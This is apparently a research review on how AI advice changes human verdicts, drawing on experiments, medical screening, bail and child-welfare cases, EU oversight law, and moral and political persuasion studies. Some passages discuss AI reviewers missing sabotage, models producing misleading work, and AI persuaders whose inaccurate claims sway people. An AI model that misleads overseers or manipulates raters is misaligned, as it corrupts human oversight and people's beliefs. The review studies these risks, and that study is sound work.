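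Under this procedure, accuracy rose from about 88% on first verdicts to 93.2%, slightly above the AI's own accuracy but not significantly different from the accuracy when advice was always shown. About 87% of changed verdicts were right, mostly because the AI was very accurate. Only 54% of the verdicts people kept after the AI contradicted them were right, because people also kept their verdicts in 41% of the cases where the AI was correcting a real mistake.

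Confidence was a poor guide to which changes of mind were correct. People who rejected wrong advice were more confident than people who made errors, but people who correctly switched to the AI's answer were not. An overseer who sent every hesitant change of mind for review would therefore send many correct ones.

Letting people choose when to see the AI's advice also did not make them more accurate overall than showing it on every pair. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 80 participants could ask for the AI's answer and did so on 27% of pairs. They followed it more readily when they had asked for it, whether it was right or wrong.

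### A second person breaks the tie

In all these procedures, the judge who disagreed with the AI also settles the disagreement. Agudo and colleagues suggest giving that decision to a third party. Berger and colleagues tested a simple version of this, the hybrid confirmation tree. One person and the AI first judge the case separately. If their verdicts match, the shared verdict stands. If they differ, a second person judges the case without AI advice, and that verdict is final. Every final verdict is therefore one that at least one person reached independently. On a question with two possible answers, the second person's verdict also matches either the first person's or the AI's.

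If both people are right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and all their errors are independent, then

accuracy = *h* × *a* + *h* × [*h* × (1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*) × *a*]

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The bracket is the share of cases where they disagree, and the second person settles a fraction *h* of those correctly. With people who are right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time, the tree is right 82.6% of the time. That beats both the AI and a majority vote of three such people, which would be right 78.4% of the time. With people this accurate, the tree beats both only within a narrow range of AI accuracy. If the AI's accuracy rises to 85%, the tree's rises to 84.7%, slightly below the AI's. If the AI's accuracy drops to 65%, the tree's drops to 76.3%, below that of the majority vote.

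When people and the AI share errors, the tree beats both alternatives over an even narrower range of accuracy. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, calculated that if people and the AI make nearly identical decisions, the tree can't beat both at any level of accuracy. But if people share errors with one another and not with the AI, the tree can beat a human majority even when the AI is somewhat less accurate than the people. On six real datasets, the tree was up to 10 points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28–44% fewer human decisions.

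Berger and colleagues compared the tree with ordinary AI advice on the ten datasets described earlier, which contain 41,809 human verdicts. They used the verdicts people had given without advice to calculate what the tree would have decided for every possible pair of people. The tree was more accurate than advised judges in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled data. The smallest gain, on beer reviews, was too small to matter in practice.

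It also did better in 11 of 16 comparisons where the AI explained its advice, about equally well in two and worse in three. Those three were all on spotting fake hotel reviews, where a tie-breaker whose accuracy was close to chance often overruled a much more accurate AI.

The main drawback is the extra time it takes from a second person, who had to break the tie in 20% of cases for expert endoscopists and 49% for the hotel reviews. (The paper's results section gives the lower figure as 22%, but its table of costs gives 20%.) The tree therefore used between a fifth and a half more human labour than the advised judges it outperformed, which may explain some of its advantage.

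The benefit of a human tie-breaker depends heavily on how accurate that person is. Berger and colleagues divided people into three groups by their unaided accuracy. The weakest group did 17 points better when a strong performer broke their ties than when they received AI advice, and the strongest group did 5.6 points better. With a weak performer as tie-breaker, all three groups did 1 to 3 points worse than with AI advice. An organisation with a few excellent judges should therefore save them for disagreements.

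Nobody in this study worked as a tie-breaker. A real tie-breaker would know that a colleague and an AI had disagreed, and might take more care or try to guess which verdict came from the AI. The tie-breaking verdicts also came from people judging without advice in an experiment, whereas tie-breakers who use the same AI on other cases every day may have absorbed some of its errors, as Vicente and Matute's participants did.

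### Higher accuracy with less protection

The tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advised judges when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. The difference comes from how the two procedures handle disagreements. When the AI was right, tie-breakers sided with it 71% of the time, while advised judges deferred to it only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong, tie-breakers rejected its answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for advised judges.

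The next table applies these rates to the disagreements in 100 cases. The last column shows what would happen if the AI's verdict always stood.

| Disagreements settled correctly, per 100 cases | Advised judge | Confirmation tree | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong (21 cases) | 7.1 | 14.9 | 21.0 |
| AI wrong, first person right (13 cases) | 10.4 | 6.1 | 0 |
| Total | 17.5 | 21.0 | 21.0 |

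Accuracy rises because the AI is right more often than it is wrong in the disagreements. The tree gains 7.8 verdicts in the first row and loses 4.3 in the second. On these pooled figures, the tree is no more accurate than the AI alone, but it keeps nearly half of the human corrections that an organisation would lose by always following the AI.

Much of what protected advised judges from the AI's mistakes was their reluctance to take any advice, right or wrong. A tie-breaker has no earlier verdict to defend, and the cases that an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too, so tie-breakers frequently make the same mistake as the AI. On the signal detection measure used earlier, tie-breakers were only slightly better than advised judges at separating right AI answers from wrong ones, with a *d*′ of about 0.48 compared with 0.43. They did better mainly because they sided with the AI more often,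 in 64% of disagreements compared with 29% for advised judges.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If all errors are equally bad, the tree is the better procedure on these data. If accepting an AI's mistake is more than about 1.8 times as bad as wrongly overruling it, the advised judge is better, because the 4.3 lost catches then outweigh the 7.8 extra corrections. An overseer who uses an AI reviewer to approve another system's actions may well be in that position, because approving a dangerous action may do irreversible damage, while blocking a harmless one usually wastes some time.

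Protecting the first person's objection also matters more when an overseer mainly worries that the AI reviewer will fail, for example by missing sabotage or sharing a blind spot with the system under review. The objection is then the safeguard, and a tie-breaker who performed as in these data would overturn it slightly more than half the time. A model that learned to produce work that misleads people could make this worse, because the tie-breaker would see the same misleading work as the first person.

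An overseer can treat the two kinds of disagreement differently. Berger and colleagues contrast the tree with a hierarchy, in which a proposal passes only if both reviewers approve it. A mixed rule could send a case to a tie-breaker when the AI objects and the person approves, but let the person's objection stop the action when the AI approves. This would uphold every such objection but cause more false alarms. It would still miss any dangerous action that the first person and the AI both approved, so the overseer would also need a second person to judge a random sample of the cases where they agreed.

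## Evidence from hospitals, courts and public agencies

Researchers running an experiment can record what people conclude without AI, but hospitals, courts and public agencies rarely do. A doctor or official usually sees the AI's output along with the case and records a single decision, so there is no unaided judgment to compare it with.

Many organisations do record an override rate, the share of cases in which the final decision departs from the AI's recommendation. If people never move away from a recommendation they already agree with, then

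override rate = initial disagreement rate × (1 − acceptance rate)

Suppose officials override the AI in 10 cases out of 100. They may have disagreed with it in only those 10, or they may have disagreed in 40 and deferred to it in 30. The override rate is 10% either way, but the AI changed no decisions in the first situation and 30 in the second.

Outcomes are often missing too. If a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether that defendant would have returned to court. If radiologists clear a mammogram, the woman has no biopsy, and a cancer they missed may go undetected for years. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome needed to check it.

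### A second look in breast screening

Breast screening comes closest to recording both the AI-assisted and the unaided judgment. In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied this programme at 12 sites in the PRAIM project, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Radiologists could choose for each scan whether to use viewing software with AI.

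The software had a "safety net" for the scans the AI rated most suspicious. The radiologist first read the scan without seeing the AI's marks. If the radiologist called it normal, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted a second look. The radiologist then kept or changed the verdict. The table covers the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the software.

| Step | Women | Share of the previous step |
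|---|---|---|
| AI found the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Radiologist called it normal and saw the alert | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist changed the verdict | 1,077 | 48% |
| Consensus conference recalled the woman | 541 | 50% |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 | 38% |

About one in five changed verdicts led to a cancer diagnosis. A changed verdict only meant that colleagues should discuss the scan, so this rate is less poor than it would be if each one were a diagnosis of cancer. The 204 diagnoses were 12% of all the cancers found in this group. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, but this is true only where the second radiologist had also called the scan normal, because either reader's suspicion was enough to bring the case to the conference.

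Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and the outcomes of those cases were still unknown when the study came out. Without those outcomes, nobody can tell how well the radiologists separated correct alerts from wrong ones. If none of the rejected alerts pointed to a cancer, the radiologists accepted every correct alert and 43% of the wrong ones. If 219 of them did, the radiologists accepted 48% of each kind, which is no better than chance. Both calculations assume that the women whose accepted alerts led to no diagnosis were free of cancer. Eisemann and colleagues planned to examine the rejected alerts after two to three years of follow-up.

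The first reading was also partly aided. The radiologists' worklist showed which scans the AI had tagged as clearly normal, so a radiologist who opened an untagged scan knew that the AI had not judged it clearly normal.

### When the AI calls a scan normal

The "normal" tags allow a rough check for the opposite danger, that reassurance from the AI makes people miss things. In the AI group, radiologists sent 8,032 tagged scans to the consensus conference anyway, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. Overriding the tag was therefore right in only about 1% of recalls, but those 20 cancers would have been missed if the AI had cleared the scans automatically.

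In the control group, where neither radiologist submitted a reading with the AI software, doctors found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the AI had classed as normal. That is about 23 per 100,000, compared with 13 per 100,000 in the AI group. The tags may have made radiologists or the conference less thorough, as in the laboratory studies where readers missed more cancers that the AI had also missed. But with so few cancers, chance could explain the difference, and nobody assigned the scans to the two groups at random.

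The lack of random assignment affects the main comparison too. Some radiologists read the tagged scans in the AI software and then switched to other software for the rest, so the control group got more of the suspicious scans. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to scans that were about equally likely to be read with or without the AI software. After the correction, the AI group had 6.7 cancer diagnoses per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the control group, and the recall rates were similar. Before the correction, the figures were 6.4 and 6.0, and the AI group had the higher recall rate.

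More diagnoses are also not always better. The clearest increase, from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that may never become dangerous. The smaller rise in invasive cancers could be due to chance. A biopsy can confirm that the AI flagged a real lesion, but it can't show whether the woman benefited from having it found.

### Keeping the first readings separate

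In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists read each of 15,356 mammograms without seeing the AI's results. The AI then acted as a third reader and could send scans to the conference on its own. The conference members could see its output.

| | Two radiologists | Two radiologists and AI | Added by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
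| Cases sent to the conference | 1,403 | 2,264 | 861 |
| Women recalled | 689 | 838 | 149 |
| Cancers found | 105 | 115 | 10 |

The conference dismissed 712 of the 861 cases that only the AI had flagged. Finding ten more cancers therefore took 861 more discussions and 149 more recalls. The safety net in PRAIM had a much better ratio, partly because its threshold was stricter. The AI in PRAIM marked 1.5% of scans as highly suspicious, while the one in Lehnen and colleagues' study flagged 8%.

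Because the radiologists had not seen the AI's results, the researchers could also compare the kinds of mistakes each made. The nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were all of a type that tends to grow slowly. The AI missed 13 cancers that radiologists found, and four of those were triple-negative, an aggressive type. The sample is small, but it suggests that counting cancers alone would understate the radiologists' contribution. If the radiologists had seen the AI's output first, they might have missed some of those 13 too, and the AI would then have appeared to miss fewer cancers than it did.

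None of these figures includes cancers that both radiologists and the AI missed. The MASAI trial in Sweden addressed that problem by counting the cancers that appeared between screening rounds. According to Sánchez, it randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard reading, and found 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that the extra cancers found at screening were not offset by more missed ones. The trial compared separate groups, so it can't show how often the AI changed a radiologist's mind.

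### Unaided detection in colonoscopy

An organisation that records unaided verdicts still has to consider whether earlier use of the AI has changed them. In the laboratory, people who had worked with a faulty AI kept repeating its mistakes after researchers removed it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for a related effect in ordinary medical work.

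Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. From then on, they switched it on or off depending on the date of the examination. Budzyń and colleagues compared the colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those they performed without it in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

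If the AI caused this fall, comparing AI-assisted with unaided examinations from the same period would exaggerate its benefit. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before the AI is introduced, and afterwards in 30% with it and 22% without it. A study that began after the introduction would find an eight-point benefit, but the detection rate with the AI would be only two points higher than before.

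The study can't establish that the AI was responsible. It looked back at existing records, and the patients differed between the two periods. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected number of adenomas, and more were men, which raises it. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but other differences may have mattered. Zhou (2025), commenting on the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that it does not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. She adds that it is unclear whether all the later patients had been assigned at random to examinations without AI. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

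A later Norwegian study found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations in the first phase and 30.0% in the last. Among experienced doctors, the rates were 28.3% and 27.2%.

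The two results may both be right. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. The AI also didn't measurably help their experienced doctors, who may therefore have had little reason to depend on it. Their study included only six experienced doctors, so it can't rule out a fall of around five points, close to the Polish figure.

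The Polish arrangement is the more worrying one for an overseer to copy. An organisation that switches an AI reviewer off for a random share of cases will get unaided verdicts from people who use the AI the rest of the time. Measuring performance before introducing the AI gives a second baseline that the AI cannot have affected.

### A randomised trial of risk scores in court

In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees a score that estimates the risk of a missed court date or a new crime. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and Imai (2024) analysed an experiment that randomly determined whether a judge received such a score and its recommendation. They asked whether this information made the judge's decisions to impose cash bail more accurate.

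A judge can make two mistakes here: releasing someone without bail who then breaks the rules, and imposing bail on someone who would have complied without it. The second can't be observed in any individual case. Randomisation makes it possible to compare the totals anyway, as these invented figures show:

| Per 1,000 defendants | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| No cash bail, defendant complied | 560 | 580 |
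| No cash bail, defendant broke the rules | 140 | 120 |
| Cash bail imposed | 300 | 300 |

Because the cases with a score were chosen at random, about the same number of defendants in each column, *G*, would comply if released without bail. The judge imposed unnecessary bail on *G* − 560 people without the score and *G* − 580 with it, which is 20 fewer whatever *G* is. There were also 20 fewer mistaken releases with the score, so it prevented 40 mistakes per 1,000 cases in this example.

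In the real trial, the recommendations did not improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions. Overall accuracy can stay level while decisions change in opposite directions, and there are some signs that this happened. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which analysed preliminary data from the trial, found little overall effect on decisions. But it reports suggestive evidence that the score made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men rated as risky.

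They also found that the recommendations might be too severe unless a community considers missed court dates and new crimes very harmful. If they are too severe, a judge who ignored a harsh recommendation was not necessarily relying too little on the tool. The score can estimate how likely a defendant is to break the rules, but someone still has to decide how much risk justifies bail.

A single judge made all the decisions in the trial, so other judges might respond differently. However, the wider literature is consistent with the trial's result. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It also finds that researchers know little about how responses vary from judge to judge.

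### Judges who override the algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions in which judges could override an algorithm's recommendation, and asked whether each judge's overrides improved on it. They could not observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, so they relied on similar cases reaching both strict and lenient judges. Lenient judges sometimes release defendants whom strict judges would detain, which provides information about how those defendants behave.

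"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion", a study of bail decisions, found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of that group made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm. These judges appeared to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to dramatic events.

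A court could not have distinguished these two groups by their override rates. It might take frequent overrides as a sign of healthy independence, or try to reduce them and silence the few judges who were adding something. The results also do not show that 90% of judges have nothing to contribute. The judges saw the recommendation before they decided, so overrides record only the disagreements that remained after they saw it, and some judges may have dropped sound objections.

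### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a rare natural test of wrong advice. Call screeners there see a risk score for each family when they decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. For a time, the system miscalculated some of the inputs, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared those scores with the ones the system should have produced.

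The screeners changed their behaviour after the tool was introduced, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong. This was true even where overriding a high score required a supervisor's approval.

This result is more encouraging than those of most laboratory experiments on wrong advice. One likely reason is that the screeners had heard the caller's allegations and could consult the family's records, so a miscalculated score could conflict with what they already knew. They had also done the job before the tool existed. A rater who knows a case only through an AI's summary has neither advantage.

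In this study, a "wrong" score is one that was miscalculated, which is a narrower meaning than in the experiments. A corrected score is still only a prediction, and a miscalculated one might fit a particular child's situation better. There was also no record of what each screener would have decided without a score. The comparison therefore shows that the screeners noticed a problem in many of the cases with faulty scores, but it does not show how many sound decisions those scores changed.

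### Checking default judgments

Courts also do a lot of routine work in which the right answer can be checked against documents. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, the court may rule for the creditor by default if the paperwork meets the legal requirements. Staff attorneys in Los Angeles spend about four minutes on each of these cases. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted a default judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it.

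The researchers built an assistant that checks each requirement, recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", and quotes the passages it relied on. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it. The answer key was the majority view of three trained annotators. The averages in the last row cover all seven requirements and are calculated from the published figures.

| Correct decisions on | Unaided students | Students with the assistant | Assistant alone |
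|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit for suing | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Whether the request matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% |
| Average of all seven requirements | 88% | 94% | 93% |

Students with the assistant were more accurate than unaided students and about a quarter faster. Some accepted wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, but as a group they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. After subtracting the losses from wrong advice, the assistant's help led to about 76 more correct decisions out of 1,428. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant also did slightly better than the assistant alone, though that difference could be due to chance.

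The quotations may explain why the students did better than people in many of the earlier experiments. They let a student check a payment date in seconds instead of spending a long time searching 55 pages of filings for it. The assistant helped less when students had to reason about the documents rather than search them.

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. On payment dates, the published rates imply that unaided students wrongly rejected about 42 valid cases and missed 3 defective ones. With the assistant, they wrongly rejected about 23 and missed 1. Only 11 case reviews involved a defect serious enough to prevent judgment, too few to show reliably whether the assistant helps people catch such defects. Unaided students rejected 8 of the 11, and students with the assistant rejected 9.

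Worledge and colleagues counted cases of harmful and helpful reliance by comparing a student who had the assistant with a different student who did not, so the counts reflect ordinary differences between people as well as the assistant's influence.

The unaided students were also a much stricter baseline than the court itself. They had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. Unaided performance can thus vary widely with how much time and structure people have. An organisation could test how much a checklist and a few more minutes would improve decisions before crediting an AI with the improvement. The researchers plan a year-long study with the Los Angeles court, which should also show whether staff keep checking the quotations once they are used to the tool.

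### What the law requires of human reviewers

Lawmakers have generally responded to the risk of over-reliance by requiring that a person be able to disagree with the AI. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including many used in medicine, courts and public services. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse an output. The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026, and from a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to as late as December 2027 and the second to as late as August 2028.

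For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

The two-person check protects against a false match only if the two people make different mistakes. If each wrongly confirms a false match 30% of the time and their errors are independent, both will do so in 9% of cases. If the same resemblance fools them both, the figure could be as high as 30%. Both people also start from a match the system has proposed, whereas in the tie-breaking procedure described earlier, the first person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer.

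European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation can't avoid this rule by having an employee sign off on whatever the system recommends. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

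In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the rule to some scores that a person acts on afterwards. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Whether a lender does so depends partly on whether the score changes its decisions. A bank that nearly always refuses people with low scores may be deferring to the score, or its staff may be reaching the same conclusion from the same financial information.

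The UK's Information Commissioner's Office advises organisations to monitor how often, and why, reviewers accept or reject an AI's output. It warns that if reviewers routinely agree and can't show that they assessed the output, their decisions may count as solely automated. This is a sensible warning sign, but it relies on the override rate, which will also be low if reviewers check every case carefully and the AI is nearly always right.

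None of these rules requires an organisation to record what a person would have concluded without the AI. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and organisations that use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. A log of recommendations and final decisions is enough to calculate an override rate. To calculate a changed-verdict rate, the organisation would also need the reviewer's first answer. The software in PRAIM collected this by showing its alert only after the radiologist had called a scan normal.

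## Judgments of value, where no answer key exists

When a radiologist clears a mammogram, the woman either has cancer or does not, even if nobody finds out for years. AI developers also ask raters which of two replies they prefer, or whether a chatbot should have refused a request. If the developer wants to measure the rater's own preference or moral view, no outside record can show whether the rater's unaided or AI-assisted verdict was right.

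The basic formula then returns whatever its user assumed, because it requires *h*, the chance that the judge alone is right. If the user counts the unaided verdict as the judge's true preference, *h* is 1 and every changed verdict is wrong, but if the user counts the assisted verdict instead, every changed verdict in the same data is right.

Many value judgments also rest on factual beliefs, which an overseer can still check. Someone may oppose a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because they think it would make people stop working. An adviser could correct that belief with evidence, but evidence alone can't settle whether the payment is fair.

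### The case for the better-informed verdict

Some philosophers define what is right or good by what someone would approve of or want if they knew more. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine how the act affects everyone, and is impartial, calm and consistent.

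Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) applies a similar idea to a person's own good. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that the cause is dehydration, which milk would make worse and clear fluids would relieve. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so on Railton's account, drinking them is good for Lonnie.

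These theories favour the assisted verdict if the adviser brings the judge closer to full information. But the information has to be true, and even true information may not help if it is incomplete. A patient who learns all of a drug's side effects and none of its benefits knows more, but may be further from the choice they would make with full information.

In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1971) started from judgments that people make. He gave most weight to "considered judgments", those people make confidently when they are not upset, frightened or likely to gain from the answer. People then compare these judgments with general principles and revise whichever seems less convincing until the two fit together, a state Rawls called reflective equilibrium.

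A changed verdict can be an ordinary step in Rawls's method. An AI adviser might point out that a rater has condemned a joke about one group after accepting the same joke about another. The rater could then change either verdict, or decide that the two cases really do differ. The later verdict is therefore not automatically better under this method. But the method does give overseers a reason to distrust verdicts that raters reach in a hurry, with or without help.

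### Whether the informed self still speaks for the person

David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, doubted that one person could have all the information these theories require. To compare two lives fairly, the informed self would have to know what each is like to live. But some experiences depend on ignorance. Someone who knows all about modern city life can't experience Amish life the way a person who has never known anything else does. Letting the informed self forget each life before trying the next might avoid this, but Sobel doubted that it would produce a single reliable viewpoint for comparing them.

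Connie Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, questioned the informed self's authority. Absorbing so much information could change a person's character and concerns so thoroughly that the actual person would have no reason to accept the informed self's judgments.

The objections have more force when someone relies on the same AI adviser for years than when a rater reads one page of analysis, which doesn't make the rater a different person. But they still apply to a single case to a lesser degree. The adviser chose which considerations the rater would see, so the new verdict may reflect the adviser's priorities more than the rater's.

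This matters most when the adviser's developer uses the verdict as evidence. Suppose a model persuades raters that long, cautious answers are best, and its developer then cites their ratings as proof that the model gives people what they want. The raters' approval is sincere, but the model produced it. A different model might have won the same approval for short, blunt answers.

Jain and colleagues favor keeping people involved in oversight partly because people are "definitionally more accurate" than AI about human preferences. This is a good reason to prefer a person's verdict to an AI's guess about it, but it doesn't help us choose between a person's unaided and assisted verdicts, because both come from the same person.

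A published reply to this argument holds that people are too inconsistent for "accuracy" to be the right aim. Their conclusions depend on what they happen to have read and how someone framed the question. Their snap judgments may also be an important part of what they value. On this view, AI should learn an account of human values that is robust to inconsistency and disagreement. It might predict what a committee would decide, so there would be no real committee for anyone to manipulate.

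Someone would still have to check whether the AI had learned the right account, and the evidence for that would again be human verdicts. But the reply is right that one verdict is a poor measure of what a person values. Experiments on advice show how much a verdict can depend on the conditions in which a person gives it.

### Moral advice that pointed both ways

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT in December 2022 whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). It argued for the sacrifice in some conversations and against it in others. The researchers then showed people one of these answers and asked them about a version of the trolley problem. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a stranger onto the track.

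In that version, 63% of people judged it right to push the stranger when ChatGPT had argued for the sacrifice, compared with 25% when it had argued against it (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*). The participants knew that the advice came from a chatbot.

Eighty percent of participants said they would have made the same judgment without advice, which doesn't by itself show that they were mistaken. If nobody moved away from the advice, a 38-point gap means that the advice changed, on average, about 19% of verdicts from what people would have said alone. About the same share of participants admitted that the advice influenced them.

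The stronger evidence comes from asking participants how they would have judged without advice. Their answers still depended on which advice they had seen, and in most comparisons the gap between people given different advice was at least as large as in their actual verdicts. An overseer therefore can't recover an unaided verdict by asking for it afterwards.

The 2025 experiment tested whether ChatGPT's arguments were responsible for the effect. Some of its 1,269 participants saw the advice with an argument, and others saw the advice alone. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor".

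| Advice | Judged pushing right when advised to push | Judged pushing right when advised not to |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, no argument | 78% | 19% |

Removing the argument from the advice made no detectable difference. This counts against treating the assisted verdicts as better informed, since a judge learns nothing about the case from a bare recommendation. Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice offers people an easy way out of a painful dilemma. However, the arguments were short, and better ones might have mattered more.

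Both experiments probably overstate the advice's influence on people in general. The researchers analysed only participants who could correctly identify the adviser and the advice afterwards (767 of 1,851 in the first experiment), and those people may have paid more attention to the advice than the rest did.

By the second experiment, in May 2023, ChatGPT recognised the trolley problem and no longer took a side. But *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous moral dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, meaning more in favour of sacrificing one person for the greater good. If raters follow such advice, a software update could change the moral views a developer measures, even if no rater had reconsidered the question.

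### Labels that move towards the model's

In subjective annotation, people label texts for qualities that reasonable readers judge differently, and researchers often treat the majority label as the answer key. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested what happens to that key when annotators see an AI's suggestions. Their main experiment used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people labelled each excerpt with any of 20 themes, such as mistrust or the influence of family.

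Without suggestions, a majority of annotators chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned. When other annotators saw GPT-4's labels, a majority chose 81–87% of them. With suggestions, annotators were no faster, but they were more confident in their answers. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as annotators without suggestions, so they don't seem to have stopped reading.

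The researchers then scored the same GPT-4 labels against both sets of human labels. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that match the annotators' with the share of the annotators' labels that the model finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided annotators and 0.79 against those who had seen its suggestions. A developer who used the assisted annotations as an answer key would be measuring both the model's performance and its influence on the annotators.

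The suggestions also changed what the conversations appeared to show. Unaided majorities found four excerpts in which people said they based their vaccine decisions on data, while majorities with GPT-4's suggestions found 19. A health department could draw different conclusions about its residents from the two counts.

This doesn't prove the assisted labels were worse. Unaided annotators often disagreed with one another, and someone choosing from 20 themes can easily overlook one they would accept if reminded of it. To test whether the model's labels reminded annotators of themes they had missed or whether annotators simply deferred to the model, researchers could suggest plausible labels that the model had not chosen. If annotators accepted those just as readily, the high agreement would be weak evidence for the model's labels. Agreement from a second model wouldn't settle the matter either.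 GPT-4's labels matched those of Meta's Llama model better (0.62) than either model's labels matched the unaided annotators' (0.47 and 0.44).

### Persuasion on political questions

Much larger experiments have tested AI persuasion on political issues, where opinions mix facts with values. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on 707 issues with 76,977 people in the UK. Models told to rely on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

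People changed their minds after receiving more information, but the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A full-information theory therefore might not endorse the revision.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders, including elite debaters and professional canvassers. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. The AI's advantage over the best-prepared debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speeds and message lengths.

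The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much people changed their opinions, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People also seemed unable to tell which were which, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether the listener thought the persuader had made things up. Someone who changes a political opinion after such a conversation may know no more than before.

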